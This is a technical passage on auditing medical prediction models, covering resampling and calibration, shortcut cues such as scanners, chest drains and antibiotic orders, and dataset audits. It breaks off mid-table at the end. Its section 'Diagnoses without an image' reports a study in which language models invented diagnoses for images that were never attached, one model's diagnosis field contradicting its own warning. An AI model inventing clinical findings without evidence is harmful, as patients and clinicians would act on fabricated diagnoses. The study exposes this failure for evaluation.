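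Lowering the cut-off instead of balancing the data leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged and makes the trade-off explicit. A cut-off of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. For an outcome that affects 1% of patients, keeping the default cut-off of 50% after balancing is equivalent to using a cut-off of 1% on the true risk, which means accepting up to 99 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. A developer who does this probably does not notice the trade-off.

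If doctors choose a cut-off for clinical reasons and apply it to inflated risks, they will treat too many patients. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this with net benefit, which subtracts the false positives, weighted by t/(1 − t), from the true positives, where t is the cut-off. For the ovarian models trained on balanced data, the net benefit was negative at cut-offs of 30% or more, which means that using them would have been worse than treating nobody.

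### Other kinds of model

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to six algorithms, including random forests, which average many decision trees. It compared four resampling methods against making no correction in 18 scenarios. In every scenario, the models trained without a correction were calibrated at least as well as those trained on resampled data. Resampling led to overestimated risks, which recalibration couldn't always correct.

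*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in real patient data. It retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and changed only the balance of the classes. The AUROC fell by a median of 0.002 with oversampling and 0.01 with SMOTE, and undersampling made no significant difference. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes, got worse with all three methods. The models' calibration intercepts also show where the simple correction works. The third column below shows the formula applied to the share of events in each dataset.

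| Outcome and model | Share with event | Intercept expected after balancing | Original data | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

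For logistic regression, the formula is almost exact. For the boosted trees that predict death, it fits undersampling but not the other two methods, perhaps because flexible models can fit the copied or artificial patients without raising everyone else's predicted risk as much. Subtracting 3.03 from the log-odds of the SMOTE version would make its predictions much too low. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) also found that a formula-based correction can leave tree-based models poorly calibrated. In a random forest, the average prediction depended on settings such as the number of features considered at each split.

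*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* reports more favourable results for corrections of this kind. In its simulations and data from a stroke trial, calibration was very poor without a correction and results were generally better with one, for both logistic and tree-based models. It is safer to estimate the constant from data with the original balance of outcomes. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this, the median intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where undersampling had left about 25 events for 24 features.

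Adding a constant can't correct predictions that are too spread out. The calibration slope measures this spread; 1 is ideal, and lower values mean the predictions are too extreme. In the diabetes data, a model built with AutoGluon, an automated modelling tool, had a slope of 0.98 on the original data and 0.17 after SMOTE. At a slope of 0.17, two patients whose predicted log-odds differ by 3 really differ by only about 0.5. The model's AUROC also fell, from 0.84 to 0.73.

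The calibration intercept can also reveal an unreported correction for class imbalance. In the study by Andersen and colleagues, one logistic model for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 even with the original data. About 3% of those patients had the event, and at that rate training on balanced classes would give an intercept of roughly −3.5, so the original training procedure may already have weighted the classes.

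### The case for resampling

Some studies still defend resampling. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem* found that resampling significantly increased recall (sensitivity) and improved the Brier score, but also led to overestimated risks. The study argues that such a model can still be useful when doctors only need to separate low-risk patients from high-risk ones. But higher recall at a fixed cut-off is weak evidence for resampling, because lowering the cut-off can also raise recall.

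A higher AUROC would be a better argument for resampling, since moving the cut-off can't change it. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared methods on five datasets with two tree-based models and concluded that SMOTE usually improves discrimination enough to justify a small loss of calibration, but that undersampling becomes dangerous as imbalance grows. Andersen and colleagues found one clear gain in AUROC. For low blood sugar in intensive care, with 3.7 million measurements, undersampling raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118, so the predicted probabilities were much worse.

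The evidence favours training on the original data and setting the cut-off separately. If resampling improves the AUROC on test data with the original balance, a developer can keep it and recalibrate the model. Andersen and colleagues tested only resampling to equal numbers of events and non-events, and milder resampling may do less harm.

### One weight for two groups

An under-represented group can get wrong predictions even when the outcome is common. Suppose a clinical sign raises a severity score by 2 points per unit in 90% of patients and lowers it by 1 point in the other 10%. The sign averages zero and varies equally in both groups, and the model has a single weight w for everyone. Least-squares training minimises the squared error, which is proportional to

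0.9(w − 2)² + 0.1(w + 1)²

The squared error is lowest at w = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. When the sign increases by one unit, the model raises every patient's predicted score by 1.7 points, although the actual score falls by 1 point for patients in the minority. The model looks good overall because its squared error is 78% lower than that of a model that ignores the sign. But for patients in the minority, its squared error is more than seven times as large as that of the model that ignores the sign.

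More data with the same mix would give a more precise estimate of the same weight. Even equal numbers from both groups would give a weight of 0.5, which still has the wrong sign for the second group. The model needs a separate weight for that group, and how precisely it can estimate that weight depends on how many of the group's patients are in the data. With 900 patients in one group and 100 in the other, the standard error is about three times as large for the smaller group, if the scores are equally noisy in both.

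A complete reversal is an extreme case, and more often a clinical sign is probably less informative in one group, where the shared weight makes it an overweighted feature. A logistic model also compromises between the groups, though its shared weight is not exactly the weighted average of theirs.

SciTechDaily's *What AI Learned From Cancer Slides Shocked Researchers* describes a Harvard Medical School study that tested four models for diagnosing 20 types of cancer from tissue slides. Accuracy differed by race, sex or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. The models were worse at distinguishing lung cancer subtypes in African American patients and in men, and breast cancer subtypes in younger patients. Men are unlikely to be scarce in lung cancer data, so underrepresentation probably doesn't explain every gap. Kun-Hsing Yu, the study's senior author, attributes the errors to the models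 detecting demographic traits in the tissue and relying on patterns linked to those traits.

Telling a model which group a patient belongs to doesn't reliably reduce the differences between groups. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) added this information to the questions for a chest X-ray model, for example by asking whether "this female patient" had pneumonia. The differences shrank for some findings, such as lung opacity, but not for pneumonia.

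### Diagnoses without an image

Language models' medical recommendations can depend strongly on how the patient is described. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes an analysis of more than 1.7 million model responses to clinical cases, in which the recommendations for the same medical condition changed with the patient's stated race, gender, income or housing.

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University asked three models that can read images, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to describe a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a skin mole and give a diagnosis. Vohra told the models that one image was attached but attached none, so they had no clinical evidence. The prompt either gave no description of the patient or used one of 12 combinations of age (32 or 65), sex and race (white, Black or "brown"). Vohra ran each version of the prompt 100 times on each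 model, which produced 11,700 responses.

The models could leave the diagnosis empty. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), the university's own account, reports that they declined to answer in about 82% of cases and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. Most of the invented diagnoses came from GPT-5.4. The rates in the paper imply that it invented a diagnosis in about half of its responses, compared with about 4% for Claude and less than 1% for Gemini.

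The description affected both how often GPT-5.4 named a disease and which disease it named. It gave a diagnosis in 11% of chest X-ray responses when there was no description, 64% when the description was of a Black patient, 55% for a white patient and 34% for a "brown" patient. The table shows its most common diagnosis for some of the descriptions, and how many of 100 responses gave that diagnosis.

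| Described patient | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man, 32 | Collapsed lung (54) | Multiple sclerosis (70) | Benign mole (47) |
| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis (77) | Neurosarcoidosis (34) | Benign mole (43) |
| White man, 65 | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (41) | Glioma (63) | Melanoma (40) |
| White woman, 65 | Hiatal hernia (43) | Meningioma (58) | Melanoma (30) |
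| Black woman, 65 | Sarcoidosis (34) | Meningioma (61) | Seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth (47) |

When the image was missing, Claude rarely invented a diagnosis, but for a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole" it named melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. When Vohra changed the phrase to "skin lesion", none of 100 responses named a disease. In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, the written reasoning included a warning that the image was missing, but the separate diagnosis field still listed melanoma. Hospital software that reads only that field would receive the diagnosis without the warning, and a reviewer who reads only the reasoning would count the response as a refusal.

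Without an image, a model should predict the average risk for people of the patient's age, sex and race. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black Americans. Vohra notes that the experiment can't show whether the model's answers reflect biased training or accurate knowledge of these differences. But accurate knowledge wouldn't justify naming melanoma almost every time. Sapio cites an estimate that fewer than one in 10,000 moles become melanoma. The risk is higher for people who have a mole examined, but most moles are still benign.

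The false statement about an attached image probably encouraged the models to invent answers, although software could also tell a model that a scan is attached after failing to retrieve it. The 94% is how often an answer appeared, and the paper reports no results for the confidence scores that the models had to supply. It also doesn't trace the answers to particular training data. The experiment does show that a model can give a specific diagnosis from only a description of the patient, with no clinical evidence.

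### Checking each group

An audit for imbalance starts by counting the patients and events in each group, in both the training and the test data. A group can be a small share of a large dataset and still have enough events, while a group that makes up half of a small dataset may have too few.

The auditor then checks calibration within each group by comparing the average prediction with the observed frequency, and also by measuring the calibration slope or comparing predictions with outcomes within bands of predicted risk. Comparing averages alone would miss the error in the example with the shared weight of 1.7, where the average prediction for the minority is correct because the sign averages zero, but the model ranks those patients in reverse. These checks use recorded outcomes, so they can't detect diagnoses that doctors missed in one group. If they find a difference, recalibrating by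 group is one possible repair.

Each estimate also needs a confidence interval. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 5% for a group of 300 patients, and 9 of them, or 3%, have the event. The Wilson method, which works better for small numbers than the standard formula, gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.6%. The model may be well calibrated for this group, or it may predict three times the true risk. With 90 events among 3,000 patients, the interval would be 2.4% to 3.7%, and the overestimate would be clear. Sensitivity needs an interval too. If a model finds 34 of 40 cancers in a group, its sensitivity there is 85%, with an interval of 71% to 93%.

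Published studies rarely allow such checks. The Dutch trade article *Bias bij medische AI blijft vaak buiten beeld* (ICT&health) reports on a review of 545 validation studies of commercial radiology AI products. Only 77 studies (14%) gave both the number of patients and the performance for at least one demographic group. The reviewers also used Wilson intervals to examine studies of tuberculosis detection and found that 67% of the reported datasets may have had too few patients for a reliable analysis by sex.

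## How an accidental cue comes to carry too much weight

A model trained on correct labels and plenty of patients in every group can still go wrong if something other than the disease correlates with the label, such as the look of a scanner's images or a doctor's order for antibiotics. Training gives this cue a weight that fits the training data, and the weight stays the same when the cue no longer predicts the disease.

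### Two hospitals and a scanner

Suppose a developer trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays from two hospitals, with equal numbers of patients from each. Pneumonia affects 30% of the patients at hospital A and 3% of those at hospital B. The hospitals use different scanners, and a network can tell their images apart.

Before anyone looks at the lungs, the odds of pneumonia are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 at A and 0.03/0.97 = 0.031 at B. On the log-odds scale these are −0.85 and −3.48, so the look of A's scanner gets a weight of about 2.6, the difference between them. By comparison, a spiky outline adds only 1.04 in the Mayo model.

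Take a scan with findings that multiply the odds of pneumonia by 10. The model predicts 81% if the scan comes from A and 24% if it comes from B, and both predictions are right. Then hospital C, where 3% of patients have pneumonia, buys the same scanner as A. The model predicts 81% for this scan at C, but the correct figure is 24%.

| Findings multiply the odds by | Prediction at C | True probability at C |
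|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 30% | 3% |
| 10 | 81% | 24% |
| 25 | 91% | 44% |

In the last row, the model is more than 90% confident of pneumonia in patients who mostly don't have it.

Every scan at C has the same surplus of 2.6 in its log-odds, so the AUROC at C does not reveal the error, but subtracting 2.6 would correct the predictions. If C had one scanner like A's and one like B's, no single constant would correct them. The model would give a probability of 30% to a patient with neutral findings on the first scanner, but 24% to a patient on the second whose findings multiply the odds by 10.

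### When using the hospital is legitimate

The hospital is useful information as long as the model runs only at A and B and the prevalence of pneumonia at each stays the same. A doctor at A should also suspect pneumonia more readily. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues that older adults have a higher risk of pneumonia in general, so a model that learns this may predict better elsewhere too.

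The cue causes errors when it no longer predicts the disease, for example when the model moves to C, when A replaces its scanner or when A starts admitting different patients. If A's 30% partly reflects a looser definition of pneumonia, the cue causes errors from the start, because it predicts how A labels patients.

Some correlations hold at every hospital but still mislead, because treatment creates them. For instance, asthma can look protective in data on pneumonia deaths because doctors treat pneumonia patients who have asthma more intensively.

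### Why training favours simple cues

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a simplicity bias in deep networks. When several features predict the label, networks tend to rely more on those that are easy to fit, such as a watermark or a colour cast, than on more complex ones that matter medically.

An early preference can last because the slope of the loss, p − y, shrinks on average as the network's predictions improve. Suppose half of the patients have the disease and a scanner cue agrees with the label in 95% of patients. At first the network predicts 50% for everyone, so each patient pushes the log-odds with a strength of 0.5. Once the network has learned the cue, it predicts 95% for patients with the cue and 5% for patients without it. The push is now 0.05 for patients in whom the cue agrees with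 the label and 0.95 for the rest, an average of 0.095. A sign in the lungs that matched the label in every patient would therefore get only 19% of the push it had at the start.

Half of that remaining push comes from the 5% of patients in whom the cue is wrong. A large network can memorise these patients one by one, as it memorises wrong labels, and then little is left to make it learn to recognise the disease. Delzer and Bender note that so few exceptions don't prevent a network from learning the shortcut.

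This crowding out requires a strong cue and a flexible model, or training that stops early. A logistic regression trained to its lowest loss reaches the same weights regardless of the order in which it learns them. The cue in the two-hospital example is also much weaker. A model that uses only the hospital still has 87% of the average push of a model that predicts the overall rate of 16.5% for everyone, so ample push remains for the model to learn a separate weight for the disease.

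Jabbour and colleagues studied strong cues in chest X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. Networks could predict a patient's sex from the image with an AUROC of 0.96, and whether the patient was older with an AUROC of at least 0.90. The team then skewed the training data so that heart failure was correlated with being 63 or older, and tested on patients without that skew. Standard training gave an AUROC of 0.66 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.77). When the team kept the inner layers of a network trained on an unskewed pneumonia task and retrained only the last layer, the AUROC was 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The X-rays evidently contained usable signs of heart failure that standard training had largely failed to use.

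### Pneumonia across hospitals

Developers usually test a model on patients set aside at random from the same source as the training data. In such a test set, the cue predicts the label as well as it did in training, so relying on it improves the results. In the two-hospital example, a model that ignored the lungs and ranked patients only by hospital would have an AUROC of 0.74 and perfect calibration.

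*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. The difference between Mount Sinai and the NIH is about 3.8 in log-odds. The team trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH and tested it on new patients.

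| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

Ranking the combined test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank images from the same hospital, so the AUROC fell within each one. Calculating the AUROC separately for each source is an easy check that needs no outside data.

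Pooling the data doesn't seem to have harmed the network. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and the one trained only on NIH images scored 0.750 at the NIH, both close to the pooled network's results there. At Indiana they scored 0.756 and 0.725, below the pooled network's 0.815, although Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide. The main problem was the test, which overstated how well the network could detect pneumonia from the lungs.

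To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they drew sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on combined test images and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the combined images and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The fall at Indiana is consistent with crowding out, but the confidence intervals for the two Indiana figures overlap.

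The network had many ways to recognise a hospital. A separate network trained for that task correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place to show left and right were especially informative. But when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the marker would not have concealed which hospital an image came from.

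Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so the log-odds of pneumonia were about 0.36 higher for a ward image.

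Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons for Mount Sinai's high rate. Most of its X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its labelling software counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The first reason makes the hospital a fair clue to the disease itself, but the second only links it to how the X-rays were labelled. The data don't show how much each contributed.

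### COVID-19 from two sources

An image's source can perfectly predict its label. In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical training set in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 positive images came from an online collection assembled largely from published figures, and its negative images came from an NIH collection of 112,120. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. The BraTS brain-tumour scans carry a similar risk.

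The network did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish data, where positive and negative images came from the same region and research team, and found a similar drop when they tested those networks on images from the original sources. But the Spanish negatives came from one hospital and an earlier period, and the positives from several hospitals, so differences between sources remained. Simpler models did no better, and neither did a stricter label that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

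Heatmaps had highlighted the left–right markers, among other regions, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The positive image's log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63, and the negative image's rose by 13.85. That rise multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn a prediction of 0.1% into 99.9%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log-odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised its log-odds by 6.57. These results come from individual images, so they show that the cues could dominate a prediction, but not how often they did.

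The University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021), an announcement of the journal version, describes the models as ignoring clinically significant signs. The paper itself concludes more mildly that a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive. It changed the opacity of the lungs as well as the markers and image borders, so the images did contain real signs that a model could learn.

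Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. In images from new hospitals, networks could also recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that relies on it will pass the external test.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* searched COVID-19 collections for two cues, sharpness and contrast. It used detector networks that should do no better than chance unless the positive and negative images differ in the property being tested. The detectors found both cues in COVIDx, an early open collection that computer scientists assembled, and neither cue in three collections that medical professionals curated. Careful collection probably helps, but a clean result covers only the cues that the detectors can recognise,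 so differences in markers or positioning could remain.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A model can learn to recognize signs of treatment instead of the disease itself. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in X-rays that showed no drain.

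The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. When it reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without. The patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

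Drains are standard care everywhere, so an external test would contain the same cue. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on drains may perform well at new hospitals and still be of little use. It would be most likely to fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated.

Relying on the same cue can look like bias against a group. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a gap in pneumothorax detection between men and women, who had drains at different rates in the data. The gap was statistically significant in CheXpert (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the data for drains (p > 0.1). This suggests that drains caused much of the gap, though it doesn't prove that balancing removed it entirely. Adding more patients of the sex with worse detection, the obvious remedy for an under-represented group, might have helped little.

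### When doctors' orders give the answer away

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good example of leakage because doctors often act on a suspicion before the patient meets the formal criteria. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model used antibiotics as predictors. A patient on antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, but usually because a doctor already suspects an infection.

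*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how the model performed before doctors acted. 2 Minute Medicine's summary, *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, reports that in 84.8% of sepsis cases, signs of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. A program that only watched for those signs could therefore have flagged about 85 of every 100 sepsis patients "early" without telling their doctors anything new. The same summary reports that when the team kept only the predictions made before the first such sign, the AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that before doctors ordered a blood culture, the model gave higher risk scores to only 53% of the patients who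 developed sepsis.

Another possible explanation is that records contain less data early in a hospital stay, which would make any model worse. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which Epic had redesigned in response to earlier criticism, on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, and it fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they ended the evaluation at the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate blood test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Scarce early data therefore needn't make a sepsis model perform no better than chance, although the two studies covered different patients. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

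An auditor should repeat this test for each kind of order. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, removing predictions made after orders for cultures and antibiotics did not change the AUROC under one widely used definition of sepsis, but removing those made after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. The auditor should also check when any text was written, because a discharge note may already mention the outcome.

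### Auditing the data before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for searching a dataset for such risks before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. The method, from a team at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, takes two measurements of every recorded attribute, such as age, clinic or image size.

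Utility is how much the attribute alone reveals about the label. The method calculates it as mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here A is the attribute, Y is the label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the two-hospital example, the uncertainty about pneumonia is 0.65 bits when the patient's hospital is unknown and averages 0.54 bits once it is known. The hospital's utility is the difference, 0.11 bits, or 17% of the original uncertainty. G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and for the number of categories.

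Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the inputs. The auditor trains a network to predict, say, the hospital from the X-ray, then calculates the mutual information between predicted and actual values on images held out of training.

For images, the disease can distort this measure. In the example, 91% of pneumonia patients come from A, so a network that recognised pneumonia could often guess the hospital even if the scanners were identical. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks for patients with and without the disease. It doesn't do this when the inputs describe causes of the outcome, as they may when the outcome is death. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, so separating patients by outcome would create a link between injuries and serious disease that doesn't otherwise exist.

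An attribute is a likely shortcut if it scores high on both measures. Drenkow and colleagues ranked the attributes of 25,331 skin images from the ISIC 2019 collection, where the task was to separate malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
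| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes describe the image and when it was collected, so an audit of patient characteristics alone would have missed them. The networks could recover an image's original height even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, probably because height is a proxy for the camera or clinic.

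The team also estimated how much damage a utility as small as 0.05 could do. They added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it matched the label, trained a classifier and tested it on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. At the utility of the riskiest attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to an upper limit, because a network can always detect the artificial mark and a real cue's relationship to the label rarely reverses completely.

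The text data were 5,201 passages from medical records, and the task was to classify whether a doctor's wording was stigmatising, as when the doctor writes that a patient "claims" to brush their teeth. For two of the three types of wording, medical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, since all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black.

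The tabular data covered 34,386 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, with death as the outcome. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading, which the table stored as a negative number. Ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure were also easy to detect. Ventilator use is a sound sign of severe illness, but it also depends on a doctor's decision, which may differ between hospitals. Drenkow and colleagues accept that experts, not the method, have to judge whether such attributes are shortcuts, because a genuine cause of the outcome can also score high on both measures.

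High detectability scores also don't show that a model uses an attribute. In the intensive-care data, attributes with high detectability were usually easy to recover from a trained model's internal values (rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.92), but a model can contain information that has little effect on its predictions.

The more serious limit is that G-AUDIT can examine only attributes that someone has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes this criticism of all audits based on recorded categories, because they miss properties of the image signal that never reach the clinical records. Drenkow and colleagues write that their method would have found the chest-drain problem automatically, but it would have needed drain labels, which a radiologist had to add to the NIH data after noticing the pattern.

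Clustering can help find a cue that nobody has recorded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features and compared the groups' error rates. Only 17% of the cases in the high-error group had drains, against 84% in the low-error group, so a reader comparing the two sets of images would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The procedure did not usefully separate the subtypes in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* also objects that training tends to make networks discard irrelevant properties of an image, so clustering would miss them. The objection is weaker for a shortcut, because a network that relies on a cue has to keep it in its internal features.

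## Reading the weights of additive risk models

Additive models are the easiest clinical models to audit because each feature contributes separately to the log-odds and an auditor can read each contribution. An auditor can still miss a fault that several columns share, and a weight that fits the records perfectly can still be dangerous.

### Coefficients and their units

In a logistic regression such as the Mayo model, a coefficient is the amount that one unit of a feature adds to the log-odds, so an auditor has to allow for units when comparing coefficients. One way is to multiply each coefficient by a realistic difference between patients. For example, the Mayo score rises by 0.98 between the ages of 50 and 75, almost as much as it does for a spiculated nodule.

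Many analysts multiply each weight by the feature's standard deviation instead. This measures how much a feature matters across all patients, but it can hide a large weight on a rare feature. If 1% of patients have a feature with a weight of 2, the feature's standard deviation is about 0.1 and its standardised weight is only 0.2. Yet having the feature still multiplies a patient's predicted odds by 7.4. The original weight is also necessary when searching for confident errors, because they may occur only in that 1%.

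### One shortcut in three columns

In the two-hospital example, the look of hospital A's scanner had a weight of about 2.6. Suppose a developer builds a table for the same task with three columns that reveal where a scan came from: the hospital code, the scanner manufacturer and the file format. Each hospital has one scanner, so the three columns are identical, and the predictions depend only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 2.6, 0 and 0 give the same predictions as 5, −3 and 0.6, so ordinary logistic regression does not favor either set.

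A penalty on large weights changes this. Ridge regression adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. Putting 2.6 on one column gives a sum of squares of 6.8, while putting a third of it on each of the three columns gives 2.3, so ridge regression splits the weight equally. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* gives the general rule that each of k identical columns gets 1/k of the weight that one column would get alone. The lasso penalises absolute values instead. It tends to keep one column from a correlated group and discard the others, as *Modelling of the breadth of expression from promoter architectures* explains. With a weak penalty, the weights would be roughly as follows.

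| Method | Hospital code | Manufacturer | File format | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2.6 |
| Lasso (one possible result) | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

None of the ridge weights stands out. Each multiplies the odds by 2.4, less than the 2.8 for spiculation in the Mayo model, but together they multiply the odds by about 14. If the auditor deleted the hospital code and retrained the model, the other two columns would get weights of about 1.3 each and the predictions would hardly change. The lasso puts the full weight on one column, where it is visible, but the choice of column is arbitrary, so the column's name may not identify the hospital.

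Before reading any weights, the auditor should therefore look for groups of columns that predict one another, and then add up each group's contributions. A common check is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a column's variance that the other columns can predict. *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients* screened its columns with the lasso and reported factors below 5 for all that remained. A factor of 5 still means that the other columns can predict 80% of a column's variance. Screening also removes only the duplicate columns, so in the example above the shortcut would remain in the model with its full weight of 2.6.

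### Shape functions and importance scores

A single weight can't describe a risk that is high at both ends of a scale, as it is for body temperature. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each f is a shape function, which gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. Logistic regression is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line. Modern GAMs usually divide a continuous feature into bins and give each bin a constant score, so the curve looks like a staircase. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves are sums of many small decision trees. Some GAMs also have terms for pairs of features, and an auditor can view each of these terms as a heat map.

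Software usually shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, and adjusts the constant β₀ to compensate. A score above zero then means the feature raises a patient's risk compared with the average. A feature's importance score is the average size of its contribution, ignoring the sign.

Like standardised weights, this score favours common features. If 5% of patients have a condition that adds 1 to their log-odds, its importance is about 0.1. A laboratory value that moves every patient's log-odds up or down by 0.2 has an importance of 0.2, so it ranks higher. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, found no single best way to rank features. They suggest combining several measures, including the fall in AUROC when a term is removed and the largest contribution the term can make for any patient. The last measure would rank the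 rare condition first. For models with fewer than about 50 terms, they prefer to show experts every term in a familiar clinical order. Ranking becomes necessary in larger models, such as their second example, which predicted hospital readmission from 3,956 features.

### What to look for in a curve

After ordering the features, the auditor inspects each curve for wrong signs, jumps, dips and regions with few patients, and asks a clinician what could have caused them. Caruana and colleagues' main example, a model that predicts death from pneumonia, had most of these patterns.

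| Pattern | Example in the pneumonia model | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
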